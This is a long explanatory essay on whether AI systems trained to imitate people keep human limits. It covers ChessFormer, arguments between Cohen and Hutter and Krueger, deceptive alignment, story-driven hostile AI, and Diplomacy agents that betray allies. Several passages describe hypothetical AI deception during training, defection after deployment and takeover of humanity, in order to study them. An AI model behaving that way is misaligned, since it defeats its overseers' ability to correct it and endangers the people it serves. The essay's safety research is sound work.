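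A filter for unsafe outputs leaves the problem in place because the filter can be wrong too. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard responses a learned safety check rejects, then pick the highest-scoring response that remains. Selection can favour unsafe responses that get past the check. The paper studies a remedy called coverage control, which limits how far selection can move away from the filtered distribution, much as a quantilizer's cap does. However, filtering also raises the probability of the responses that pass. If the check passes half of all responses, any unsafe response it misses becomes twice as likely before selection begins. If selection can then multiply that probability by at most 10, the response can become up to 20 times as likely as it was originally.

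## A chess model that outplays the people it copied

Chess is a good test of whether a model that imitates people inherits their limits, because chess players have numerical ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models, called ChessFormers, to predict the moves of fairly weak players. Two of them became stronger than anyone whose games they had learned from.

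### The experiment

The games came from Lichess, a free online chess site whose public database holds about a billion games from January to October 2023. The researchers made three training sets, with players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a 50-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on each set. Each model took a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and learned to predict the next character. The training included no board, rules or player ratings, and no reward for winning.

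To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves. They had already rated these levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by playing them against bots trained to imitate human players. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature 1, the model draws each move with the probability it learned, as a faithful imitator should. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely moves, and at 0.001 the model nearly always plays the most likely one. At that setting, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives the first a rating closer to 1450. Under the usual rating formula, a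 player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them. Neither model beat its cap at temperature 1, and the model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap at all.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at temperature 0.001. For each move, they compared Stockfish's estimate of the model's winning chances with the average estimate for 100 moves drawn at temperature 1. The low temperature raised the estimate from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, and the model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. The gain was uneven and exceeded five percentage points in some positions. This fits the way weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering.

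### Averages and majority votes

An exact copy could not have done this, at least if all the demonstrators contribute equally to the data in every position. Suppose there are k players, and player i takes action a with probability fᵢ(a). A model that predicts their pooled moves perfectly learns the average,

f(a) = (1/k) × Σᵢ fᵢ(a).

If action a earns reward r(a), the model's expected reward is

Σₐ f(a) r(a) = (1/k) × Σᵢ Σₐ fᵢ(a) r(a).

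The right-hand side is the average of the players' expected rewards, and the same holds after averaging over positions. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so the copy does no better than the best player.

Lowering the temperature breaks this proof, because the model no longer draws from the average. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three players each find the best move half the time and otherwise make a mistake, with a different mistake for each player. Their average gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each mistake a probability of 1/6.

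| Temperature | Best move | Each of the three mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 8.3% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature close to zero, the model in effect takes a majority vote. It picks the best move because all three players sometimes choose it, while only one player makes each mistake. This also works with a single player who makes random mistakes, since that player's most common move is still the right one. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always taking the most probable action beats the best demonstrator, then so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

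The vote does not correct mistakes that people share. If all three players find the best move 45% of the time and otherwise make the same mistake, that mistake gets 55% of the vote. A low-temperature copy then makes the mistake every time and plays worse than any of the three players.

### Why the strongest players were the hardest to beat

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player with random errors added, but that the same relation does not hold between 1500 and 2000 players. To check this, they measured how evenly people's choices were spread over the legal moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Choices were spread most evenly in the set capped at 1000 and least evenly in the set capped at 1500. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes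 a different model despite the name, also found low-rated play inconsistent and hard to predict.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three models. Positions that occur so often are mostly openings and endgames, while many decisive blunders happen in between. A simpler explanation may be that a model of this size can't play above about 1500 without seeing the board. That would also explain why the 1000 model gained about 500 points, the 1300 model about 200 and the 1500 model none. Training a larger model on the games of 1500-rated players would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers' explanation gets some support from a simulation in which five artificial experts labelled data with different random errors. The model also beat the best expert there when the experts were diverse and the temperature was low.

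### What a low temperature does to the safety argument

People who run language models often lower the temperature. Zhang, Lu and colleagues, whose work on reward training is discussed below, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and only from the most likely words, those making up the top 95% of the probability. The usual way of running an imitator therefore already departs from copying.

Lowering the temperature moves a copy away from human behaviour, but it makes rare disasters rarer. The invented trader in the quantilizer example did nothing 40% of the time and caused a crash 1 time in 10,000. A copy at temperature 0.5 would cause a crash about 1 time in 32 million, whereas quantilizing made crashes more common. But at a temperature close to zero, the copy does nothing every morning and makes no money. Like a vote, a low temperature favours what is common. This improves chess because most players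 are trying to find good moves and often succeed, but it also makes the copy always repeat a bad habit that most people have.

Lowering the temperature has a limited effect on any single decision. If the most common move has probability p, no move becomes more than 1/p times as likely, which is also the cap for a quantilizer with q = p. Over a whole game these factors multiply, as they do when a quantilizer selects separately at each step. Suppose the most common move has a probability of one half at each of 38 moves, about the length of the games in the experiment. Someone drawing from the human distribution would choose the most common move all 38 times in about one of every 275 billion games, while the low-temperature copy does so in every game.

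The argument for imitation therefore has to specify which human limits it relies on. If a trader is harmless because of tiredness and careless errors, a low-temperature copy may not be harmless. But the copy probably keeps the limit if the trader is harmless because hardly any trader would think of crashing the market.

### Knowledge that no one person has

The proof about exact copies assumed that every demonstrator contributes equally to every situation, but lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 50%. If each wrote 90% of the text on their own subject, an exact copy of the combined text would score 82% at temperature 1 without voting (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The guarantee for q = 1 still holds relative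 to the group, but not relative to any one member.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this and two related effects on invented facts, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. They first simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest in different ways. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but stayed close to the experts' level at temperature 1. In a second test, the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model answered almost perfectly even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

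The third test used questions that required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. Combining facts in this way goes beyond removing errors, although the facts were simple and the experts artificial.

How impressive such results are depends on what "better than humans" means. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes beating the best individual overall from beating the best person on each question. Averaging out errors and drawing on specialists can achieve the first. The second requires something more, such as combining different people's knowledge, spotting patterns that people miss, or using knowledge that people can't put into words. Cunningham found little evidence of the second in 2023, and ChessFormer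 is an example of the first. Zhang and colleagues describe its improvement as "just denoising of errors", not evidence that it finds solutions a human expert could not.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers behind MIRI's 2016 agenda, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training on human text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8,051, 83, 97" could pick 83 and 97 and multiply them. A model that has read only "8,051" has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Similarly, the experimenters who wrote a paper's results section only had to report what happened, but the model has to predict it. Yudkowsky adds that, like an actor playing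 a fool, a mind can predict someone's mistakes without being prone to them.

In a reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a model could become much smarter than a human in the limit, but thought we could infer little from the difficulty of perfect prediction about models far from that limit. For example, if rock-paper-scissors players could see their opponent's move in advance, but only in strongly encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the code, while winning a third of the time would still be easy. Christiano thought it more important to ask whether a model is clever in order to predict people or because it copies the steps of their reasoning.

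Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that knowing what the training objective would reward does little to predict what a model with limited resources will learn. Random human errors may take too many resources to predict, and the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that causes it. If so, an imitator would tend to learn systematic errors, which a majority vote cannot remove.

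The commenter titotal argued that a future model trained on every human game would learn to play human chess, and that Stockfish would still easily beat it. Commenter Tom Shlomi replied that the order of the text matters. If the training games state the winner before the moves, a user can start a new game with "White wins" and get stronger play than the average game contains. ChessFormer, published a year later, partly supports both positions. It outplayed the people whose games it learned from without such a prompt, but at its best the 1000 model was still slightly weaker than the weakest Stockfish level it faced.

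*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, later offered an example from astronomy. It imagines training an AI on texts up to 1601 and having it predict the positions of Mars in Tycho Brahe's journal. Brahe never worked out the laws of planetary motion, but an AI that did would predict the journal better. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which a transformer learned to predict orbits accurately without learning Newton's mechanics. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and looks for the cause in the kinds of solution that transformers tend to learn.

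A model trained to predict people accurately can come to understand more than they do, but this isn't guaranteed. Better understanding also doesn't necessarily change what the model does. A perfect predictor of an ordinary trader, run at temperature 1, still trades like that trader. There is a separate dispute about whether a strong predictor would also learn to plan without human limits.

### Gains from imitation and gains from reward

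Today's models outperform human mathematicians in some ways, but developers also train them with rewards, so their performance does not show what imitation alone can achieve. For this reason, one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the question of a model trained purely on human text "academic in 2024".

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes chess networks trained only to imitate a slower, stronger chess program. They play at up to human master strength with almost no search, but their strength isn't evidence of how well a model can play by copying people. The paper then uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for wins and draws in self-play, to make one of these networks stronger than imitation alone had made it.

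*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of gain in language models. It compared models trained by prediction with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and with "sharpened" versions of the original models. Sharpening raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, which resembles applying a temperature of 0.25 to answers rather than words. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, sharpening raised the main model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Across three models, sharpening recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. These figures somewhat understate the benefit of a low temperature, because the unsharpened models were already running at 0.6. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning raised the main model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%,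 but sharpening gave no consistent gain.

The extra improvement came from a small share of the model's choices. The researchers let the original model write the answers, except where its most likely next word or word fragment differed from the reward-trained model's. At those points, about 4% of the text, they used the reward-trained model's choice, and this recovered 90.5% of the gain on the competition problems. Making the original model start with "Alright", as the reward-trained model does, recovered 35%. With the same opening, using the original model's most likely choice at the points of disagreement gave a score of 14.7%, compared with 18.4% using the reward-trained model's choices. So reward training had taught the model to make some decisions that a majority vote over its original predictions would not make.

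Reward training had not clearly enabled the model to solve new problems, though. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solved 61.6% and the reward-trained one 61.4%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this pattern to the fact that a problem the model never solves produces no reward to learn from. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum of training problems can overcome this, which would let a model solve problems that the original imitator could not solve in any number of attempts.

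## The dispute over whether advanced imitators keep human limits

ChessFormer beat the people it copied by making their mistakes less often, and it was still a fairly weak player. Some safety researchers worry that a far more capable imitator could differ from people more drastically, by pursuing goals more thoroughly than any person does. Michael Cohen, who in 2019 proposed copying a household of people, and Marcus Hutter make the main case against this worry in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments that it would.

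### The case for safety

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, by which Cohen and Hutter mean enough control to leave everyone else defenceless. Very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a person. But an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, because training pushes it towards behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a human's. Cohen and Hutter therefore think that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must carefully justify every step leading to it.

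This conclusion is narrower than the word "safe" suggests. An imitator that took control and ruled people harshly would fail only the first of the two tests, and the paper discusses that outcome much less.

Another weakness in the argument is its quick inference that obvious errors are unlikely. Training hardly penalizes an unlikely error, however glaring, as with the trader's rare market-wrecking trade. A copy that gives a one-in-a-million probability to an action no person would ever take has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in a million decisions.

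A random slip of this kind would not put anyone in control of the world, though. That would take a long series of coordinated steps, and the chance of ten independent slips in a row at this rate is 1 in 10^60. The critics therefore must explain why the errors would be coordinated. In most of their arguments, the explanation is a planner somewhere inside the imitator.

### Planning without human bounds

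David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, criticized Cohen on this point in 2019. He had already set out the argument in three steps in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019).

1. People make decisions partly by planning. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to predict those decisions, should learn a good approximation of the planning process behind them.
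2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. So it might end up with a planning process whose aims differ from people's. Such a process would probably pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, and be dangerous.

Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead, or whose utility has an upper limit, so that more of a good thing eventually adds nothing. A trader who wants enough money to retire at 60 has both limits. A model imitating the trader might infer the same planning process without the limits, and there would then always be a reason to gather more money or to secure it for longer. The process is shorter to describe without the limits, and in the later exchange with Cohen, Krueger presumed that most reasonable measures of simplicity would favour superhuman planning.

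The argument applies to copies of anything that plans far ahead, human or not. Krueger was quite uncertain how much the problem mattered, and listed reasons it might not. The errors might be harmless, or designers might restrict the model to forms that cannot plan. People also often know things that the model can't see, and without that context the model may learn something quite different from planning.

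### Whether the data rule it out

Cohen replied that a good predictor would consider Krueger's hypothesis and reject it almost at once. For every possible goal, there is a hypothesis that the person is a superhuman planner pursuing that goal. For most goals, such a planner would take over the world or do something similarly elaborate. The people in the data don't act this way, so these hypotheses predict the data badly.

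Suppose, for illustration, that the superhuman planner takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the human-like one. Each bit saved doubles a hypothesis's initial probability, so the superhuman planner starts out 2^1000 times as probable. Suppose also that, at a typical decision, it gives the person's actual choice a thirtieth of the probability that the human-like hypothesis does. Each decision then removes about 4.9 bits of the lead, which is gone after 204 decisions. A trader who makes ten decisions a day would make that many in about four weeks.

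Cohen and Hutter later extended this reply. They accept that in some contexts every recorded action may be the best one available. For example, most adults play noughts and crosses perfectly. But they argue that a predictor has to explain the whole dataset, and that an explanation in which people act like people in most contexts and like perfect optimizers in a few would be strangely cumbersome. They also think that Krueger's argument conflates two ideas of competence. A person who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is being very thorough, which is different from taking over the world to guarantee that wording.

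The reply is convincing about superhuman skill, which would show up in almost any record of ordinary work, but less convincing about the missing limits in Krueger's own example. Suppose one trader stops caring about money above $10 million and another never stops, but neither could pass that figure during the recorded period. They make the same trades, so the records remove no bits from whatever lead the uncapped rule gets from its simplicity.

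Records of other people would help, since many retire or give money away once they are rich. A planner with ordinary skill and no limit on ambition is just a very ambitious person. To be dangerous in the way Krueger describes, the imitator would have to lose its limits on both skill and ambition, and the data are good evidence that it would keep its limits on skill.

### Learning to plan before learning the limits

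Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was. Cohen had described an ideal predictor, which considers every hypothesis and adjusts their probabilities as data arrive. Krueger was thinking of a neural network, which has a single set of parameters that training changes step by step. In his picture, the network learns through a series of "aha" moments that each give it a more general explanation, and between them it more or less memorizes the examples that do not fit. It might discover planning first, then learn that the planning is bounded, then learn the particular shortcuts people use. Krueger feared a dangerous period before the network reached "planning like a human, warts and all".

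In ordinary training, the window need not cause harm. The network only gives probabilities for actions that people have already taken, and nobody carries out its suggestions. If it still planned without limits, it would predict new records badly, which would give its developers reason to keep training it.

A more worrying possibility is that a network could keep its unlimited planner and memorize the cases where people depart from it. It would then make few errors on familiar data, but the planner would determine its behavior everywhere else. Cohen and Hutter's general answer to arguments of this type is that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so an advanced learner will probably make any small change that improves its explanation. This answer should hold for situations similar to the training data, because memorized exceptions do not help to predict new examples.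 But changing the network's behavior in situations unlike anything in the data would not improve the fit, so training would not favor such a change.

### A planner with its own ends

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky briefly made a related argument that a system able to simulate a person doing means-end reasoning (choosing actions because they lead to a goal) must be able to do such reasoning somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the rest of the argument, this planning subroutine would probably discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and would then control them.

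Part of their answer is that the imitator needs to simulate only human planning, which is of fairly high quality but a bit lazy. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. A planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and give access to a bank account. The subroutine outputs a list of keystrokes, and no computers get made unless something else types those keystrokes. The subroutine could affect the world directly if its available actions were to write values into the memory of the machine it runs on, but predicting a person doesn't require simulating that.

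This counts against the argument as stated, because an ability to plan does not come with a goal of its own. But when the imitator acts in a person's place, it does carry out that person's plans, because it types the keystrokes that the simulated person would choose. If that person is planning a fraud, the imitator commits the fraud, so the goals that matter are those of the people it copies.

### Deceptive alignment

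In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more elaborate way for an inner planner to survive training, which they called deceptive alignment. Applied to imitation, the argument compares two networks that predict the training data equally well, so accuracy during training cannot distinguish them. One simulates what a person would do and outputs the result. The other contains a planner that has some unrelated goal and recognizes that it is in training. The planner makes the network imitate people accurately so that training will not change its parameters, then pursues its own goal once the developers deploy the system. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples involve agents trained for reward, not imitators, and that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception might happen.

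The first of their two objections to the argument itself concerns what the planner would have to believe. The planner exists only because it helps the network predict people, which requires a good model of the world people live in. It doesn't need a model of how its own choices affect that world, and it never observes any such effect during training. For the purposes of its task, its surroundings could be a short computation that ends before the next parameter update. The task doesn't require it to believe that it has a future in which to pursue its goal, or to have a theory of which object in the world it is.

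A language model has access to the relevant facts, since its training text describes how developers train and release language models. But Cohen and Hutter distinguish between knowing facts about the world and connecting one's own choices to them. Making that connection complicates the planner without improving its predictions. This seems right for a model that only predicts text, but it is less clear for one that developers later train on the results of its own actions, because the connection is then useful.

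Cohen and Hutter's second objection is that the planner could not protect itself from training. The deceptive network must contain a part that works out what a person would do, and during training the planner only has to approve that part's answer. "A rock could do that", they write. They therefore expect training to replace the planner with a constant "yes", or to reuse its parameters for something that improves the predictions. They expect this even if the two parts share parameters. Similarly, a network that learns to identify both the subjects of images and the artists of audio recordings will gradually lose the second ability if it then trains only on images.

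The weak point in Cohen and Hutter's argument is their claim that each update is very likely to change the planner's parameters. Suppose the planner gives its approval through a switch with the value 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where 1 means full approval. At z = 20, a small change in z alters the switch's value by only about two billionths as much, so hardly any of the pressure to predict better would reach the planner through it. Something else would have to degrade the planner, such as a penalty on large parameters or competition from more useful functions. Many training methods include such pressures, so a deceptive imitator looks wasteful but not impossible. Cohen and Hutter say that their objection is not a knockdown argument, and they trust it less than arguments that hold for any network design.

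The two other arguments in the paper are Yudkowsky's from 2008 and Paul Christiano's from 2016. In Yudkowsky's, the part of a predictor that directs its attention seeks control of humanity to make better predictions. In Christiano's, the predictor takes seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and could insert harmful "mistakes" when it suits them.

### Continuing a story about a hostile AI

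An imitator might also cause harm without any planner of its own, by playing a part. Cohen and Hutter take this argument from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, who considers the scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In this scenario, a model trained on human text starts treating its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It predicts that the story continues with the AI taking over the world and humanity dying out.

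Cohen and Hutter doubt that a model would draw this conclusion unprompted. People on Earth produced its training data, so it has little reason to prefer the hypothesis that a fictional AI did. A user could still set up the story, as someone did with ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to destroy humanity. Even then, the imitator would be predicting a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. They describe a strategy in outline, and it succeeds in the story because they write that it does. If someone wrote such a story in a document with a live connection to the internet, the character's actions would not conquer anything.

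The point about authors is convincing for extinction, because an accurate prediction of a human author's text will not contain a working plan that no human author could devise. But human authors do know how to write a threatening email or a command that deletes files. If the imitator's output goes straight to a mail program or a command line, a character's threat is actually sent and its command actually runs.

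Once the system is running, there is less reason to doubt that the model would infer that an AI is choosing the actions. People chose the actions during training, but the recent actions now come from an AI, and the record may contain signs of this, such as the model's name. Cohen accepted in 2019 that if people in the same position would begin to suspect that they were running on a computer, an accurate imitation would too. What the model does next would then depend on how its training text portrays AI systems, as well as on how people behave.

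### No data on people with total control

All of this assumes that human behaviour is a clear standard. A commenter on a 2024 forum post by Vasco Grilo, which shared a preprint of the paper under the paper's title, objected that the standard is unclear in the situation that matters most. The commenter pointed out that there are no data on what a person would do after suddenly gaining the power to dominate everyone else. Nobody has taken total control, but that may be only because nobody has been able to. The commenter thought some people would certainly subjugate the rest of humanity if they could.

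This is the trader's problem on a larger scale, since a record of trades does not show whether the trader was decent or only lacked the means to do harm. The training loss is an average over the situations in the record, so a situation nobody has been in, such as having total control over humanity, has no weight. Two imitators that differed only in whether they would give up that control would have exactly the same loss. Which of them training produced would depend only on how the network tends to generalize.

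One reply to the commenter drew on the second half of the paper's argument, which is that even with total control, very few people would want everyone else to die, if only because nobody would be left to praise them. Cohen had argued similarly in 2019 that modelling people as completely indifferent to human life would be an extreme error, when one should expect only moderate ones. There is plenty of evidence about whether people want humanity to survive, and it doesn't depend on anyone having ruled the world. But this reply doesn't rule out a dictatorship, which was the commenter's example.

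According to the same reply, there would probably be many imitators, none of which would become nearly all-powerful overnight, and past inventions have tended to spread through the economy. The commenter, whose view was similar, thought imitation was probably safe, mainly because he doubted it would give an AI godlike powers.

An imitator that starts in an ordinary office would have to take many steps to reach total control, and the early steps would be in situations covered by data on people. If hardly anyone takes those steps, an accurate copy will rarely reach situations the data don't cover. The objection is therefore strongest when the imitator gains power without seeking it, for instance because people hand over one institution after another to copies that work faster than they do.

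### Asking the human

An imitator could also avoid guessing by asking. In the design Cohen sketched in 2019, the system keeps several models of the person, each with a weight, and acts on their weighted average M. Before each action, it calculates how much it expects to learn from seeing the person's choice. If this is more than a threshold ε, the person decides. The expected gain in information is

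Σ wᵢ × KL(Pᵢ‖M),

where Pᵢ is the distribution of actions under model i and wᵢ is that model's weight. No term in the sum is negative. So whenever the system acts by itself, the term for the correct model is also at most ε, and the divergence from the human to the copy is at most ε divided by the correct model's weight. With ε = 0.001 nats and a weight of one half, that is 0.002 nats.

An imitator whose divergence from human behavior is only 0.002 nats can still, about 1 time in 500, take an action that people never take. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) addresses this by having the imitator deliberately underestimate the probability of every action and ask the human with the probability left over. The paper proves an upper limit on how likely the imitator is to cause an event that would have been unlikely if the human had acted throughout. This limit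 holds in unfamiliar situations too, as long as one of the imitator's models of the human is correct. Where the models disagree about what a person would do with total control, the imitator stops and asks.

The person then supplies the missing data when the imitator needs them. This removes the guesswork, but the person may still choose badly. Cohen thought in 2019 that if the demonstrators were well-adjusted, not everyone would die, however strange the demonstrators' situation became. The method also needs a person who is available and has time to answer. Ordinary behaviour cloning never asks a person, and outputs an action in every situation, even unfamiliar ones.

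### Which comes first, imitation or optimization

Christiano distinguishes optimization that produces imitation from optimization that results from it, which helps sort out these arguments. In the first case, as in deceptive alignment, a planner inside the model has an aim and produces human-like output as a means to it. In the second, the model reproduces the way people think, and because people plan, the model plans too.

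Ordinarily, both kinds of model would continue a trader's notes with the same sensible plan. But once human-like output no longer served the inner planner's aim, the first model would stop writing like the trader, while the second would continue. Krueger's argument starts with the second kind, since the model learns to plan by copying people, and ends with a planner that has lost the human limits.

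Christiano thought the language models of the time were strongly of the second kind. It was much easier to get them to optimize by having them imitate people who were optimizing than by giving them text they could predict only by solving a hard problem, such as Yudkowsky's list of products followed by their prime factors. He expected most systems to be a mixture of the two kinds, and did not think theory alone could settle the matter. For safety, it matters whether a planner with aims of its own appears before or after models become more capable than people. He treated each stronger model that still worked mainly by imitation as weak evidence that such a planner would appear later.

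In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave roughly even odds that training AI to imitate human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic, because so much of human thinking is not outwardly visible. But Christiano thought that even if all the training data showed what a person would do when trying to be nice, a model would be more likely to imitate the physical process that produced the data than to acquire a general habit of niceness.

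One participant in the discussion argued that the change is inevitable as models improve. To predict people better, a model would start to use facts about why people are as they are, for example that evolution favoured brains that save energy. A full model of the world with human brains in it would take too much computation, so the simplest workable hypothesis might be an agent that reasons about such things for its own purposes.

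Another participant thought this relied on the wrong measure of simplicity. A planner with a short description can still need a lot of computation, which counts against it in a network with limited computation for each prediction. The reply was that training penalizes complicated algorithms but not slow ones, as long as they fit in the network. The first participant believed the change had not yet happened in current models but could not name a concrete milestone for it, which makes the prediction hard to test.

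### Whether a powerful imitator can stay a pure one

More recent critics have accepted much of Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but questioned its usefulness. In a 2025 exchange about a safety plan based on the paper, one critic argued that pure imitation makes a system much less capable. Over several months, a person can go from a confused idea of a new subject to expertise. The critic thought that an imitator could copy the beginner and the expert, but not the learning that turns one into the other.

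The critic proposed a test using AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Engineers would record its progress from a rating of 0 to 2500 and train a second model to predict how it improves. The critic was sure that this second model could not continue the improvement to 3500 without self-play or further changes to its parameters. The defender of imitation at first agreed, then said that a future imitator could do it if it had access to the same game simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero does.

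If developers instead add a separate mechanism for learning, the system is only partly an imitator, and the argument from good imitation no longer applies to it. In a February 2026 essay developing this point, the critic agreed that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the people they copy are not. But he argued that a long run of original discoveries requires some test of which new ideas to keep, and that over time this test would replace what the system had learned from people. A reader answered that people also learn from results. When they pursue a smaller goal too hard, they often notice that it no longer serves what they value, and a system with human-like values might notice too.

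The dispute affects Cohen and Hutter's recommendation that regulators treat imitators more leniently than long-term planners. They worry that efforts to restrict these planners will stall if the same rules also burden safer algorithms. Such leniency would not cover many of today's most capable systems. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as agents trained for reward and kept close to a model that only predicts.

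## Diplomacy agents that plan close to human play

Designers can also combine imitation and planning on purpose, by letting an agent plan for reward but penalizing it for departing from a model of human behaviour. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Meta and their collaborators built several such agents for the board game Diplomacy. Players make and break promises throughout the game, so the agents' record gives some idea of which human habits, including bad ones, remain when planning is added to imitation.

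### Why the game rewards both alliance and betrayal

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The first to take 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Players start with three or four centres and one unit for each. On each turn they negotiate in private, but their agreements aren't binding. They then write an order for every unit and reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army over water, or support another unit, including another player's.

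All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province normally fails unless a second unit supports it. Players with three or four units can rarely attack one neighbour while guarding against the others, so they need allies. But only one player can win, and a player who trusts an ally leaves their shared border undefended.

Betrayal can raise a player's score even when the game ends in a draw. Under one common system, a player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of all players' squares. If two allies hold 12 centres each and a third player holds 10, each ally scores 37%. An ally who takes two centres from the other on the last turn scores 49%. But Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on one of Meta's agents, says that lies work only if players use them sparingly, because each one makes the other player less trusting (quoted in Dharna,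 Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*).

### Planning with a penalty

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a planning method called piKL for no-press Diplomacy, a version in which players cannot send messages and must signal through their moves. They first trained an imitator on human games. Its policy τ serves as an anchor for the planner, whose own policy π maximizes

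U(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(π‖τ).

Here Q(a) is the expected reward of action a, given what the other players are likely to do, and λ is the weight of the penalty. As with the KL penalty on the invented trader, the best policy reweights the anchor's probabilities:

π*(a) = τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take the logarithm of the formula, solve for Q(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

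U(π) = λ ln Z − λ × KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

In Diplomacy, the value of an action depends on the other players' policies, which depend on the planner's policy. So piKL assumes that every player has an objective of this form. It applies the formula to each player in turn, using the average of the others' policies from earlier iterations, and repeats this until the averages settle.

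In an invented example, the agent can support an ally as agreed, stay back to defend, or attack the ally.

| Action | Expected score | Human imitator | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the ally | 0.20 | 70% | 72.8% | 0.2% |
| Stay back | 0.17 | 28% | 21.6% | under 0.1% |
| Attack the ally | 0.30 | 2% | 5.7% | 99.8% |

Always attacking would raise the expected score by about 0.11 over the imitator's, but it would diverge from the imitator's policy by 3.9 nats. At λ = 0.1 the penalty for that divergence is 0.39, far more than the gain. At λ = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.039, and the agent attacks almost every time.

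### A soft penalty compared with a hard cap

A quantilizer with q = 0.1, which can make no action more than ten times as likely as it is among people, would attack in 20% of such positions, whether the attack was worth 0.30 or 0.90. If people attacked a thousand times less often, the quantilizer's limit would also be a thousand times lower, but for piKL at λ = 0.01, an extra 0.07 of expected score would make up for the rarity. piKL's sensitivity to score is a weakness if the scores are unreliable, because a modest overestimate is enough to make a very unusual action likely.

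The soft penalty has an advantage when the choice of action matters little. If the three actions had nearly equal scores, piKL would leave the human probabilities almost unchanged, while the quantilizer would still discard nine tenths of the human distribution for a trivial gain.

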